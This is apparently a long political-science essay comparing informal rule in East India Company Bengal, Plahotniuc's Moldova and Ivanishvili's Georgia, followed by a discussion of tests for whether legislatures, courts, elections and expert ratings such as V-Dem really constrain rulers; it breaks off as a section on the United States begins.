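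In Bengal in 1766, the people best placed to stop the Company were probably its own employees. Clive's officers gave him far more trouble than the Nawab or the emperor did. When he cut their extra pay that year, nearly 200 of them planned to resign together, just as more than 50,000 Maratha troops were advancing towards an area where a Company brigade was stationed. Clive sent for replacements from Madras, arrested the leaders of the protest and relied on Indian battalions to keep order, and the protest collapsed within weeks.

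### Who answered for the famine?

The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the Company's directors in London that at least a third of Bengal's inhabitants had died. Some later historians think far fewer died. Hastings's letter, which Hunter printed in *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), also gives the Company's revenue for these years.

| Year | Conditions | Net revenue, million rupees |
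|---|---|---|
| 1769–70 | Failed harvests | 13.1 |
| 1770–71 | Famine and mass death | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | Aftermath | 15.3 |

The last of these figures was higher than the one for the year before the crops failed. Hastings wrote that revenue had not fallen with the population because it was "violently kept up to its former Standard".

One method was a tax called *najay*, which made the people left in a village pay the rent of neighbours who had died or fled. If 30 households owed 10 rupees each and 10 of them disappeared, the other 20 owed 15 each. The villages that lost the most people paid the heaviest tax per survivor. Hastings says the custom was old and that the government had not ordered it this time. In normal years people hardly noticed it.

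The division of government made it hard to say who should have helped. The Nawab's side was responsible for public order but had no money of its own. The Company had the money and the army, but officially it was only the tax collector. The criminal courts were also still the Nawab's, but Hastings reported that the Company's influence had destroyed their authority. He wrote that the regular course of justice had stopped and "every man exercised it who had the Power of compelling others".

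The people held to account for these years were mostly the go-betweens. On the directors' orders, Hastings arrested Reza Khan in 1772 for embezzlement and for profiting from grain during the famine. An inquiry cleared him two years later. Parliament investigated Clive too, but mainly over the fortune he had taken from an earlier nawab, and the House of Commons eventually praised his services to the country.

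The directors gave up the arrangement largely because it was losing them money. Banglapedia, an encyclopedia of Bangladesh, adds that Company officials had been plundering the country through private trade since Clive left in 1767. Hastings put more emphasis on secrecy. Governing through the Nawab's old officials had concealed the Company's power from foreigners, but it had also let landholders and officials at every level hide what they collected. After seven years, the Company still had no regular way of finding out how much that was.

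In 1772 orders from the East India Company reached Calcutta to abolish Reza Khan's post and "assume openly" the management of the revenue. No institution in Bengal had any say in the change, though the title of nawab survived for another century. Hastings had a reason to make the old system look bad because he was defending these reforms, but he also reported figures that embarrassed the Company, his employer.

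### How Plahotniuc governed Moldova

Vladimir Plahotniuc made his money in oil, banking and hotels. By 2016 he owned four national television channels and was the main backer of Moldova's Democratic Party. The party had won 19 of the 101 seats in parliament in 2014, and over the next three years defections from other parties increased its group to about 40. Opponents said Plahotniuc had bribed or blackmailed the defectors.

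In January 2016 the parliamentary majority proposed Plahotniuc as prime minister. President Nicolae Timofti refused to nominate him, citing doubts about his integrity, so Plahotniuc's ally Pavel Filip took the job instead. The refusal was legal and final, but it kept Plahotniuc out of office without reducing his control over the government. His godson, Andrian Candu, was speaker of parliament. According to bne IntelliNews' *Moldovan oligarch Plahotniuc gets 19-year sentence in $1bn bank fraud case*, Plahotniuc led the Democratic Party from the end of 2016 to mid-2019, so the party's ministers also had an ordinary reason to listen to him.

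Prosecutors were also useful to Plahotniuc. In 2014 thieves took $1 billion, about an eighth of Moldova's annual GDP, from three Moldovan banks (AP, *A Moldovan oligarch and ex-opposition leader gets a 19-year sentence*, 2026). In October 2015 prosecutors arrested Vlad Filat, a former prime minister and Plahotniuc's main rival, over the theft. A court convicted Filat, perhaps rightly, but prosecutors did not charge Plahotniuc until after he had lost power.

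The next president, Igor Dodon of the opposition Socialists, was elected in 2016 and refused to appoint some of the government's ministers or sign some of its laws. Several times from 2017 on, the Constitutional Court briefly suspended him so that the speaker or the prime minister could sign instead. The court argued that a president may not block appointments indefinitely. But his veto was close to a façade, because it lasted only until someone else could sign.

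Courts also annulled the June 2018 election of Andrei Năstase, an opposition politician, as mayor of Chișinău, the capital. They did so because he had urged people on social media to vote while the polls were open. The European Union responded by withholding €100 million in aid.

### Two governments in June 2019

Moldova held a parliamentary election in February 2019 under a new electoral system that Plahotniuc's Democrats had helped to introduce. The Socialists won 35 seats, the Democrats 30, and ACUM, a pro-European alliance led by Năstase and Maia Sandu, 26. The Socialists were pro-Russian, so they seemed unlikely to govern with ACUM. Unless they did, any majority would need the Democrats.

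The constitution lets a president dissolve parliament if it fails to form a government within three months. Most people took the deadline to be 9 June.

1. On 7 June the Constitutional Court counted the three months as exactly 90 days and ruled that time had already run out.
2. On 8 June the Socialists and ACUM, with 61 of the 101 seats between them, made Sandu prime minister anyway. The court declared her government unconstitutional.
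3. On 9 June the court suspended President Dodon for refusing to dissolve parliament, and made Filip acting president. Filip dissolved it and called an election for September.
4. For the next five days Moldova had two governments. Sandu had the majority in parliament, while Filip's ministers had the offices and the police, and Democratic Party supporters camped outside government buildings.
5. On 14 June the Democrats gave way, and Plahotniuc left the country. The next day the court revoked its own rulings. All of its judges had resigned by the end of the month.

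The law was the same on 15 June as it had been a week earlier. The court had probably been following the balance of power all along, and it changed course when that balance shifted.

Plahotniuc's party said it was stepping aside to end the deadlock, but he probably also had no one left to support him. Russia and the EU had both backed Sandu's government within days, a rare agreement, and the American ambassador visited the Democrats' headquarters on the day they gave way. Russia was already seeking Plahotniuc's arrest, and the new majority had promised to investigate the bank theft. If he had stayed, he would have needed police officers to keep obeying a government that no major power supported. They might have done so for a while, but they also had to consider that the new government could soon be their employer.

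The election mattered here even though the result didn't remove him directly. It gave his opponents a majority they could point to and foreign governments a reason to recognise Sandu. The imperial banner did something similar in Japan. But removing him also took an alliance between the Socialists and ACUM that almost nobody had expected. If the two had disliked each other slightly more, the court's reading of the calendar might have stood.

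Plahotniuc stayed abroad until Greece extradited him in September 2025. On 22 April 2026 a Moldovan court sentenced him to 19 years in prison for fraud, money laundering and running a criminal organisation. It also ordered him to repay more than 1.1 billion lei (about €56 million), Radio Moldova (2026) reported. He says he is innocent and calls the trial political retaliation, according to Reuters' *Moldovan tycoon Plahotniuc sentenced to 19 years in fraud case* (2026). Both sides have appealed. Popa's *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”* (2026) reports that on 16 November a prosecutor asked for 25 years and the defence asked for a new trial.

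The verdict concerns the bank theft, not how Plahotniuc later ran the government, so it is only indirect evidence of informal rule. The EU's top court ruled in November that EU governments had sanctioned him in 2023 without showing that they had checked whether Moldova's proceedings respected his right to a defence, according to Timpul.md's *Vladimir Plahotniuc câștigă definitiv procesul privind sancțiunile europene*. That ruling was not about the 2026 trial, and The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026) reports that he remains on an updated sanctions list.

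### Ivanishvili's Georgia

Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russia in the 1990s. In 2012 he founded the Georgian Dream party, which won that year's parliamentary election and made him prime minister. He resigned in 2013 and has held no public office since. He chaired the party from 2018 to 2021 and became its honorary chairman at the end of 2023.

Transparency International Georgia's *Is Georgia a Captured State?* (2020) makes the fullest case that he kept control. It put his wealth at $5.5 billion, or about 30 percent of Georgia's GDP, and listed senior officials who used to work for him:

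| Post in government | Earlier job with Ivanishvili |
|---|---|
| Two prime ministers | Managers at his bank or his foundation |
| Interior minister | Head of his bodyguards |
| Head of the State Security Service | Manager in several of his companies |
| Prosecutor general, later a Supreme Court judge | His personal lawyer |
| Head of the service that guards officials | Head of his bodyguards |

Anyone can check such a list, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a new party in a small country has few people to choose ministers from, and its founder will naturally pick people he knows. The security appointments are more suspicious than the economic ones. A bank manager may well make a competent economy minister, but prosecutors and security chiefs are supposed to be impartial, and they would be the ones to investigate Ivanishvili if anyone did.

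Insiders have described this more directly. Discussing why the country kept changing prime ministers, Irakli Gharibashvili, who had been one of them, said that "the mandate belonged, belongs to Mr. Bidzina". He was defence minister and a senior party official at the time, so he had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating. Davit Usupashvili, a former speaker of parliament from the governing coalition, said that prime ministers were not free to choose their cabinets and that Ivanishvili sometimes attended meetings about cabinet changes despite having no official status.

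Giorgi Bachiashvili, a former adviser to Ivanishvili, goes further in JAMnews' *Ivanishvili's ex-adviser arrested*. He describes prime ministers, judges and the prosecutor general coming and going at Ivanishvili's residence, and compares Ivanishvili and his prime ministers to "a cruel boss and a bunch of idiot employees". A Georgian court has convicted Bachiashvili of embezzlement, and Ivanishvili's lawyer calls his claims lies. Bachiashvili has an obvious grudge, but on the main point his account matches Gharibashvili's and Usupashvili's.

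Some formal bodies could still refuse Ivanishvili, at least for a while. Giorgi Margvelashvili won the presidency as Georgian Dream's candidate, fell out with the party and vetoed 11 bills in four years. Ivanishvili said he regretted that the president was "showing character". The party's majority in parliament usually overrode the vetoes. Margvelashvili's successor, Salome Zourabichvili, won with the party's support and had vetoed nothing by the end of 2020. She later turned against the party too, but it had already changed the constitution so that an electoral college would choose the next president instead of voters. In 2024 the college picked the party's candidate.

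Parliament did little to check the executive. In the spring of 2019 the government ignored 20 of 32 summonses from opposition groups. The courts' record was more mixed. Transparency International Georgia describes meetings in 2015 and 2016 at which leading judges reached an understanding with senior officials and Ivanishvili, then a private citizen, that neither side would interfere with the other. Judges then helped the party in political cases, while the handling of ordinary cases improved somewhat.

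Ivanishvili has still needed votes. Between the two rounds of the 2018 presidential election, his foundation promised to pay off the debts of 600,000 people, in a country of fewer than four million. Transparency International Georgia calls this vote-buying. By the same reasoning as with Montesinos's bribes, the promise also suggests that Ivanishvili thought his side could lose.

### What his party denies

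Ivanishvili insists that he is no longer a political player, according to AFP. In June 2026 the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, rejected the claim that Ivanishvili rules Georgia single-handedly, but called him a "grandmaster of politics" whose influence comes from his intelligence and selfless patriotism (Geotimes, *ირაკლი კობახიძე*, 2026). In November, Geotimes reported, Kobakhidze told an audience in Dublin that Ivanishvili plays a very important role and has an official status as the party's founder and honorary chairman, and that 54 percent of voters had chosen that party.

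This objection is only to the claimed source of the influence, and it has some merit. Jarosław Kaczyński led Poland's governing party for five years after 2015 without a post in the government, and prime ministers deferred to him. Voters still voted his party, Law and Justice, out of power in 2023. Party leaders who stay out of government are not always a threat to democracy, because voters who dislike them can vote against the party.

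A lot in Georgia therefore depends on whether voters can still do that. The Rio Times' *Georgia Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) reported in October that the party held 89 of the 150 seats in parliament and was asking the country's top court to ban five rival parties. Kobakhidze replied to critics of the case that those parties had betrayed their voters by giving up their seats and now had hardly any support. If they had so little support, there would be little need to ban them. If Georgia is now a competitive authoritarian regime, a ban on all the main opponents would move it towards a hegemonic one.

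Several of Ivanishvili's protégés have fallen. In January 2026 Gharibashvili, a former prime minister, was sentenced to five years in prison under a plea deal over financial crimes, as *Billionaire Ivanishvili turns against former proteges in Georgia* (2026) describes. He may simply have been guilty, but holding the office twice had not given him a base from which to resist.

### Signs that were visible at the time

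Clive's letters are the clearest evidence of informal rule in any of the three countries, but hardly anyone outside the Company could read them in 1765. People who lived under informal rule had to rely on other signs of it.

One sign of who held power was whom outsiders approached about matters of state. The Dutch asked Clive about boats that the Nawab's officers had stopped, and the American ambassador went to the headquarters of Plahotniuc's party to discuss who should govern Moldova. In November 2026 Israel's ambassador discussed world geopolitics with Ivanishvili, according to Sputnik Грузия's *Многовековая дружба и мировая геополитика* (2026), a report by Russian state media. One such meeting is weak evidence, because diplomats everywhere meet party leaders and rich men. It would be stronger evidence if diplomats, who have a professional interest in knowing who makes decisions, regularly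 took matters of state to someone with no office and got answers.

Another factor was who supplied an official's income and career. The Nawab lived on an allowance from the Company, and Reza Khan worked for both the Nawab and the Company. Ivanishvili's former employees are a weaker example because they had left his payroll when they took office. It would help more to know whether they could expect to work for him again, or whether he could end their political careers.

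People could also watch how officials left office. Georgia's constitution makes the government answerable to parliament, yet Usupashvili said that nobody consulted the parliamentary majority before Gharibashvili resigned as prime minister in 2015. When a prime minister loses the job without losing a vote, an election or a public argument, the decision was probably made outside formal government.

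The most revealing sign was what happened after officials refused. Timofti would not nominate Plahotniuc as prime minister, but Plahotniuc's friend got the post. When Dodon would not sign, the court found someone else who would. If officials keep refusing and the same person still gets his way, their offices are not a binding constraint on him. Establishing this takes several refusals, though. Where officials never refuse, there may be nothing to observe, which could mean either that a private ruler is in full control or that there is no such ruler.

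None of these signs is enough by itself, and critics of a government tend to notice the ones that fit their view. Georgia's case is fairly strong because public records, the governing party's own politicians and a disgruntled insider all support the same conclusion. Moldova's is stronger still, because the court reversed itself within a day of Vlad Plahotniuc's party backing down.

### How this differs from a president who tilts the rules

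Elected incumbents such as Orbán answer for what their governments do, even when they rig elections, whereas a private ruler can let somebody else take the blame. In Bengal, Reza Khan faced trial, and in Georgia, prime ministers have come and gone while Ivanishvili has stayed. But as the East India Company discovered, the people who shield a ruler from blame can also hide things from him.

Levitsky and Way's rule for classifying regimes leaves out unelected powers, so it can miss a private ruler. They classified Georgia as a democracy at the end of 2019, and a year later Transparency International Georgia concluded that one man who held no public office had captured the state.

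The biggest difference lies in what the private ruler would still have after his allies lost an election.

| | East India Company | Plahotniuc | Ivanishvili |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it or he owned | An army, and the right to collect taxes | Television channels, other businesses | A fortune, a bank, a foundation |
| What it or he borrowed from the state | Local tax officials | Police, prosecutors, judges | Police, prosecutors, judges |
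| Who could remove it or him | Parliament and the directors in London | A new majority in parliament, with foreign support | Voters, if they still have a real choice |
| Outcome | Took over openly in 1772 | Fled in 2019 | Still dominant in late 2026 |

Plahotniuc kept his money and, at first, his television channels after June 2019. But like Orbán, he had relied on things that belonged to the state, and once Sandu's government had them, he lost his political power and was left with his wealth and legal problems. Ivanishvili would probably be in a similar position if Georgian Dream lost, so he has a strong reason to prevent that. Both men resemble an incumbent who tilts the rules, because each needs his party to stay in office.

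The Company did not need anyone in Bengal to stay in office. It owned the army that a nawab would have needed to resist it, and it could replace the Nawab more easily than he could replace it. It resembled the army behind a tutelary regime more than it resembled either oligarch. Only its own directors and the government in Britain, where it was registered, could overrule it, and they were six months away by ship and mostly interested in the revenue.

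## How can an outsider tell whether an institution still constrains?

A parliament that never rejects a government bill may be powerless, or it may be so strong that the government sends it only bills it will accept. Tony Blair's government did not lose a vote in the British House of Commons until November 2005, more than eight years after it took office. Guinea's National Assembly, which existed to endorse whatever Sékou Touré sent it, did not defeat his government either, but few people would say that the two legislatures had similar power.

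Anticipated reactions make it hard for an outsider to tell whether an institution still constrains the government. A government that expects parliament to block a bill will drop or soften it before anyone outside the cabinet has seen it.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that two governments each want to raise a tax by 10 percent.

| | Strong parliament | Powerless parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Rise the government wants | 10% | 10% |
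| Most that parliament would accept | 4% | Anything |
| Rise in the bill it sends | 4% | 10% |
| Result | Passes | Passes |

If each government sends ten bills like this, both parliaments pass all ten, although one has cut every tax rise by more than half. To tell the parliaments apart, we would need to know what the governments originally wanted, which ministers rarely publish.

The strong parliament will reject a bill only if the government misjudges what parliament will accept. If ministers think parliament's limit is 6 percent when it is 4, they will ask for 6 and lose. The number of defeats therefore partly measures how well a government knows its parliament.

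Outsiders learn more when the limit on what parliament will accept changes. If an election brings in members who would accept 7 percent, and the government's next bill proposes 7 percent, the old parliament was probably holding the government back. Mexico's two-thirds rule passed a similar test when the ruling party lost seats in 1988 and had to start bargaining.

### Defeats that the ruler accepts

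Blair's first defeat is a good example of a binding constraint. He badly wanted the police to be able to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and he had argued for it personally. The Commons voted against it by 322 to 291 and approved 28 days instead, which became the law.

A leader's defeat in the legislature is little evidence of constraint if he didn't care about the bill or if he punished the people who defeated him. Brazil's military government kept a congress after 1964 and rigged the rules to give itself majorities there. Good Authority's *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* describes how the legislature still rebelled from time to time and usually faced swift repercussions. In December 1968, congress refused to let the government prosecute a deputy who had insulted the army, and the generals closed congress the next day. A count of government defeats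 would include that vote as a success for the legislature, even though the generals responded by closing it.

Later, as Brazil's government gradually loosened its control, congress rebelled more often and faced milder repercussions. The milder repercussions are more informative, since they suggest that the generals were losing the ability or the will to punish congress.

In practice, this test requires independent evidence of what the ruler wants, because he can always pretend to care about a bill he is happy to lose. Montesinos's bribes are unusually good evidence. An outsider also has to keep watching after a refusal, because a ruler can accept it and then get the same result another way, as Plahotniuc did when his friend became prime minister in his place. Egypt's government accepted defeats in its constitutional court for about two decades before it packed the court.

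### Elections that a government could lose

An election can impose the largest defeat on a government by removing it from office, but most elections don't do this, even in healthy democracies. Researchers have therefore tried to identify elections that a government could have lost, whether or not it did.

In *Which Elections Can Be Lost?*, Hyde and Marinov (2011) ask whether the government allowed any opposition, whether more than one party was legal, and whether the ballot offered a choice of candidates. If any answer is no, they conclude that the government could not lose the election. They applied this test to national elections in 157 countries between 1945 and 2006. Of nearly 2,400 first-round elections, more than 500 failed the test, including about 200 that failed on all three questions.

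The three questions overlap, but governments have held elections that pass one and fail another. In Uzbekistan's 2000 presidential election, President Karimov had an opponent, so voters had a choice. But the opponent came from the governing party, did not campaign, and admitted he had voted for Karimov. Hyde and Marinov coded the election as having no opposition.

A more common shortcut is to look at the size of the victory. Levitsky and Way suggested in 2002 that elections in which a president wins another term with more than 70 percent of the vote are generally not competitive. Hyde and Marinov show why this can mislead, using a simple formula for the official result:

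**f(x) = x^(1/(1 + β))**

Here x is the share of the vote the government would win in a fair election, and β measures how far the system tilts in its favour. If β = 0, the official result equals x.

Suppose a president wins 80 percent of the official vote. He may be very popular and have won fairly, with x = 0.8 and β = 0. But he would also get 80 percent with β = 2 and the support of only 51 percent of voters, since 0.512 to the power of one-third is 0.8. We can't tell which from the result alone. With β = 2, he could get half the official vote with the support of just one voter in eight.

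Dictators also know that a landslide looks suspicious. Hyde and Marinov point to evidence that some have falsified results to reduce their own margin of victory.

Leaving out landslides could also mislead researchers who study what keeps rulers in power. They may exclude the elections in which the ruler's control of television worked best, and then wrongly conclude that controlling television makes little difference.

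Hyde and Marinov's three questions avoid this because they don't depend on the result, but they are easy to satisfy. Iran passes, although its Guardian Council has approved only a small fraction of would-be candidates. Singapore also passes, although Levitsky and Way scored it as fully authoritarian. Hyde and Marinov made the test lenient on purpose, because other researchers can more easily remove an election that doesn't belong in the data than add one that is missing. Even so, the test excludes Chile's 1988 referendum, which General Augusto Pinochet lost even though he was the only candidate.

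A pass also doesn't mean the government would leave office if it lost. Venezuela's 2024 election would pass, but Maduro stayed in power despite good evidence that he had lost.

### When bills change in parliament

An outsider can compare the bills that enter a parliament with the laws that come out. They often differ, which suggests that the parliament is more than a rubber stamp. In OECD data on 33 non-democracies, about three-quarters of those that answered said that spending figures changed while the budget was in parliament. The political scientist Ben Noble cites these figures in *Russia new research shows even authoritarian regimes struggle to pass laws*, an article in The Conversation summarising his own study of Russia.

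Noble collected 837 bills that Russia's president or government sent to parliament between 2008 and 2013 and that later became law. He compared the text of each bill with the final law and found that bills were normally amended. One bill arrived in June 2013 as two pages about registering aircraft. By October it was 65 pages long and dealt with complex details of tax law.

Noble used statistics and case studies to show that these changes came from disagreements among ministers and other senior officials. Sometimes the government had submitted a bill in a hurry, before ministers had finished arguing about it. Sometimes a minister first learned of a colleague's plan when it reached parliament, and used the amendment stage to fight it. The changes are therefore not evidence that the Duma, the lower house, was restraining the government, since its deputies could be loyal and powerless throughout.

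Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues that parliament helps a divided government share information and keep its members to their agreements. The councils that Boix and Svolik describe do something similar for a dictator's allies. The Duma may therefore have constrained individual ministers without constraining the president.

So we can learn little from how much a bill changes unless we know who wanted the changes. It would also be a mistake to take a lack of changes as a sign of weakness, since the strong parliament in the invented example passed every bill without altering a word.

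### Courts and the dual state

A court can look independent on average while having no independence in the cases that matter most to a ruler. Suppose people bring 1,000 cases a year against a government. The government loses 45 percent of the 980 cases about taxes, pensions and building permits. The other 20 involve opposition politicians, newspapers and elections.

If the government also loses 45 percent of those 20 political cases, its overall rate of defeat is 45 percent. If it takes control of the judges who hear them and wins all 20, the overall rate falls only to 44.1 percent, even though the courts no longer constrain it in political cases.

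Ernst Fraenkel explained in *The Dual State* (1941) why a dictatorship might want courts like these. Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer, practised in Berlin until 1938 and secretly wrote the first draft there. He saw two systems operating side by side in Nazi Germany. In what he called the normative state, courts applied statutes and precedents, enforced contracts and protected property. In the prerogative state, the secret police and the Nazi party could act against their enemies without legal limits.

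The regime kept the normative state because Germany still had a capitalist economy, and businesses needed to know that a debtor would have to pay. A merchant suing over a late delivery in 1936 might have found that the courts worked much as they had ten years earlier.

But the prerogative state decided where the boundary lay, because the police could make any matter political by declaring it so. In March 1938 a Berlin court gave Martin Niemöller, a pastor who had opposed Nazi control of the churches, a sentence that he had already served while awaiting trial. The secret police immediately arrested him again and sent him to a concentration camp. Jews gradually lost the protection of ordinary law too, even in matters such as employment and rent. The merchant therefore had his rights only as long as nobody powerful took an interest in his case.

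Milder regimes have made similar arrangements. The sociologist José Juan Toharia wrote in 1975 that Franco's Spain left its ordinary judges fairly independent but sent political cases to special courts. Another example is the understanding that Transparency International described between Georgia's judges and Ivanishvili's side.

The remedy is to count political cases separately from the rest, but that requires deciding which cases are political. The formal charge is not a reliable guide, because a government can prosecute an opponent for tax offences, as Russia did with Khodorkovsky. A better method is to sort cases by who the parties are and what the ruler stands to lose, before looking at the verdicts. Even then, the count will miss people who didn't sue because they expected to lose, and cases the government sent to another court. If political cases stop reaching a court, that may be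 a worse sign than a run of bad rulings.

### What opposing the government costs

A government's critics also anticipate reactions. A newspaper that expects a ruinous lawsuit may drop a story, just as a government may drop a bill. In a New York Times essay, reprinted as The Salt Lake Tribune's *How will we know when we have lost our democracy?* (2025), Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt proposed a test based on this, which asks how much people risk by opposing the government.

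In a democracy, they argue, people can publish criticism, support the opposition or protest peacefully without fearing that the government will punish them. In a competitive authoritarian regime, they may face tax audits, petty prosecutions, defamation suits or the loss of contracts and licences. A country is no longer a full democracy when citizens "must think twice" because retribution is a credible threat. By this standard, they concluded that the United States had already ceased to be a full democracy.

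The test detects abuses that are easy to miss because each is technically legal. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt note that more than ten years after Hugo Chávez came to power, most Venezuelans still thought they lived in a democracy. The test can also be used between elections, and it covers the people who would have to act if a ruler broke the rules. In the earlier condition for obedience, a higher cost of opposition lowers q, the chance that anyone acts.

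Fear is hard to measure. Some audits of a ruler's critics will be justified, so researchers need to compare critics with similar people who stayed quiet. They also need to know how many donors stopped giving or how many law firms turned down cases, but people who are afraid may not say so.

The risk of opposing the government also depends on how many people do it. Suppose officials have the staff to punish 50 critics a year. If 100 people speak out, each has a one in two chance of being punished, but if 10,000 do, the chance is one in 200. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt use the same reasoning to urge universities, companies and law firms to resist together. Opposition can therefore become safer even if the government is no more restrained than before.

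Seeing critics face little punishment can also mislead an outsider, because a ruler has no need to punish critics who can't affect him. Montesinos put up with *El Comercio* because so few people read it. In a country whose institutions had all become façades, people might be able to criticize them freely.

### Can experts see what the counts miss?

Many researchers ask experts to weigh all this evidence instead of relying on any single count. In a guide for policymakers, the research network Democratic Erosion (2024) considers expert ratings and objective data both useful for comparing countries and following trends. It recommends records of individual events to see how erosion and resistance happen in practice.

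V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is the most ambitious of the expert projects. It is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, explain how it works:

1. Experts, most of them citizens or residents of the country they rate, answer narrow questions, such as how much violence there was around an election. They choose from a fixed set of described answers. Usually five to ten people answer each question.
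2. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others. It gives less weight to those whose answers tend to move in a different direction from their colleagues', and reports how uncertain each score is.
3. V-Dem combines the scores into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five parts: the share of citizens who can vote, whether voters choose officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. The index is the average of two figures, one that adds the parts and one that multiplies them.

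Multiplying matters because some parts of democracy are worth little without the others. Suppose a country scores a perfect 1 on four parts and 0.2 on clean elections. With equal weights, a simplification of V-Dem's method, the average is 0.84, which makes the country look like a healthy democracy, but the product is 0.2. The index takes the midpoint of the two, 0.52.

Average democracy scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that also relies on analysts' judgment, fell slightly in the decade before 2021. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether democracy had really declined or the experts had become gloomier. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh expert, but not if all of them become harsher at once, as might happen if they read the same alarming news.

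Little and Meng looked for signs that need less judgment, and found little evidence of a global decline:

- The rate at which ruling parties lost elections had been roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
- Between 2000 and 2018, presidents and other leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend.
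- The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

They accepted that rulers might have switched to subtler methods. But those methods are meant to win elections, so if rulers were getting better at them, they should have been winning more often.

Knutsen and colleagues, who all work with V-Dem, replied that Little and Meng's measures were worse than the ones they were meant to check. Little and Meng's index, which combined twelve indicators, gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the indicators had data for China, and it scored well on those because its constitution contained rules such as a term limit. Turkey got its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using the index for individual countries. But the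 index doesn't distinguish rules on paper from rules in force, which is a serious weakness if the worry is that rulers are turning real institutions into façades.

The reply also argued that objective measures depend on judgment too. In the elections data that Hyde and Marinov started, two people coding the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average, and only 58 percent on the hardest question. A measure can also be objective but useless. Anyone can check whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but that measure would count North Korea as a democracy. The philosopher Crasnow (2025) responds to the dispute in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* by separating three aspects of objectivity.

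V-Dem's data showed little sign that growing pessimism among its experts was driving the scores. General pessimism should have lowered scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no clear change. Changes in different countries had not become more alike either. V-Dem also lets experts revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any score on the relevant variables since 2019, and there was no general tendency to mark countries down.

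That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an expert whose standards had risen might apply them to the new year without revising scores for earlier years. The uneven pattern across countries is better evidence, because bad news about the world would probably not lower the scores of 32 countries without lowering those of 100 others.

V-Dem researchers later tested the idea in an experiment. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024, and 88 percent of those surveyed thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half of the 334, chosen at random, had to think about the world before they judged their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), they rated their country's trend at 0.31 and the rest rated theirs at 0.35,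 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts also rated trends in restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with global democracy. Thinking about the world first lowered their average rating from 0.71 to 0.63, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can be swayed on restaurants but not on the subject they know. That may be right, but moving one question is a very small change for people who have been reading about democratic decline for years, so the experiment doesn't rule out a slower effect from that reading.

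They also compared the experts' views with the ratings those experts had given. They estimated that replacing this gloomy group with an equally cheerful one would move the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. That shift is small, but so is the average change these experts had recorded on the same liberal democracy questions between 2012 and 2023, which was also −0.03. If the association were entirely bias, bias could account for the whole average decline. It probably isn't all bias, since an expert who has watched her own country decline has good reason to be gloomy about the world.

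Expert ratings are therefore much better evidence of a large fall in one country than of a small fall in the world average. The two sides are closer on this than their titles suggest. Little and Meng wrote in a reply to their critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that everyone agrees backsliding is happening in at least some countries. John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, who signed the V-Dem reply, also worked on *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), which used observable facts to predict the scores in three democracy indices. It found that the decline was at most modest on average, and that it began later and was milder than some of the original scores suggested.

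Part of the disagreement also disappears once we separate a tilted institution from a façade. Elections in many countries could become less fair without governments losing any less often, especially if voters were also becoming harder to please. Little and Meng's best measure, the rate at which ruling parties lose, is good at detecting elections that have become façades, but V-Dem's experts are better placed to notice the tilt.

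### Which tests are hardest to fake?

A dominant actor who wants to look constrained will try to pass whichever tests outsiders use. For example, researchers can test for election fraud by examining the digits in official results, because people who make up numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that once researchers publish such a test, officials can start randomising the digits.

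The table puts the tests in order, with the hardest to fake first. The order is a judgment, and the middle rows are close.

| Test | How a dominant actor could fake it |
|---|---|
| He loses something he badly wants, including an election, and complies for years | Pretend to want something he doesn't |
| Opposing him costs people little | Leave a few famous critics alone and punish others quietly |
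| Courts rule against him in political cases | Lose some minor ones and send the dangerous ones elsewhere |
| Experts rate the institutions highly | Use methods that experts can't see |
| Parliament changes his bills | Have loyal deputies propose the amendments |
| The law allows opposition parties, a choice of candidates and term limits | Pass the laws and approve a tame opponent |

A ruler can hardly fake a defeat on something important, because if he really gives it up, he has been constrained. Safe opposition is also hard to fake on a large scale. To make thousands of donors, editors and lawyers feel safe, a ruler would have to stop punishing them, and some would then use their freedom against him. By contrast, China's leaders gave up little by observing the term limit until one of them wanted a third term.

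The easiest tests to apply are also the easiest to fake. Researchers can look up election laws for 157 countries, but they had to wait eight years for one clear defeat in Britain's parliament. A dominant actor who holds no office can also fake the top test in a way that a president can't, by letting the government he controls lose a vote or an election, as long as the winners will give him what he wants.

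## Do the measures agree on the United States in 2025 and 2026?

In the first months of 2026, different experts classified the United States as a competitive authoritarian regime, an electoral autocracy, an electoral democracy or a flawed democracy. They disagreed about some facts, but most had followed the same news and applied different rules to it.

### The case that full democracy ended in 2025

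Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, argue that the United States became competitive authoritarian in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term. They accept that voters elected him democratically in 2024, and base their argument on how he has used the state since.

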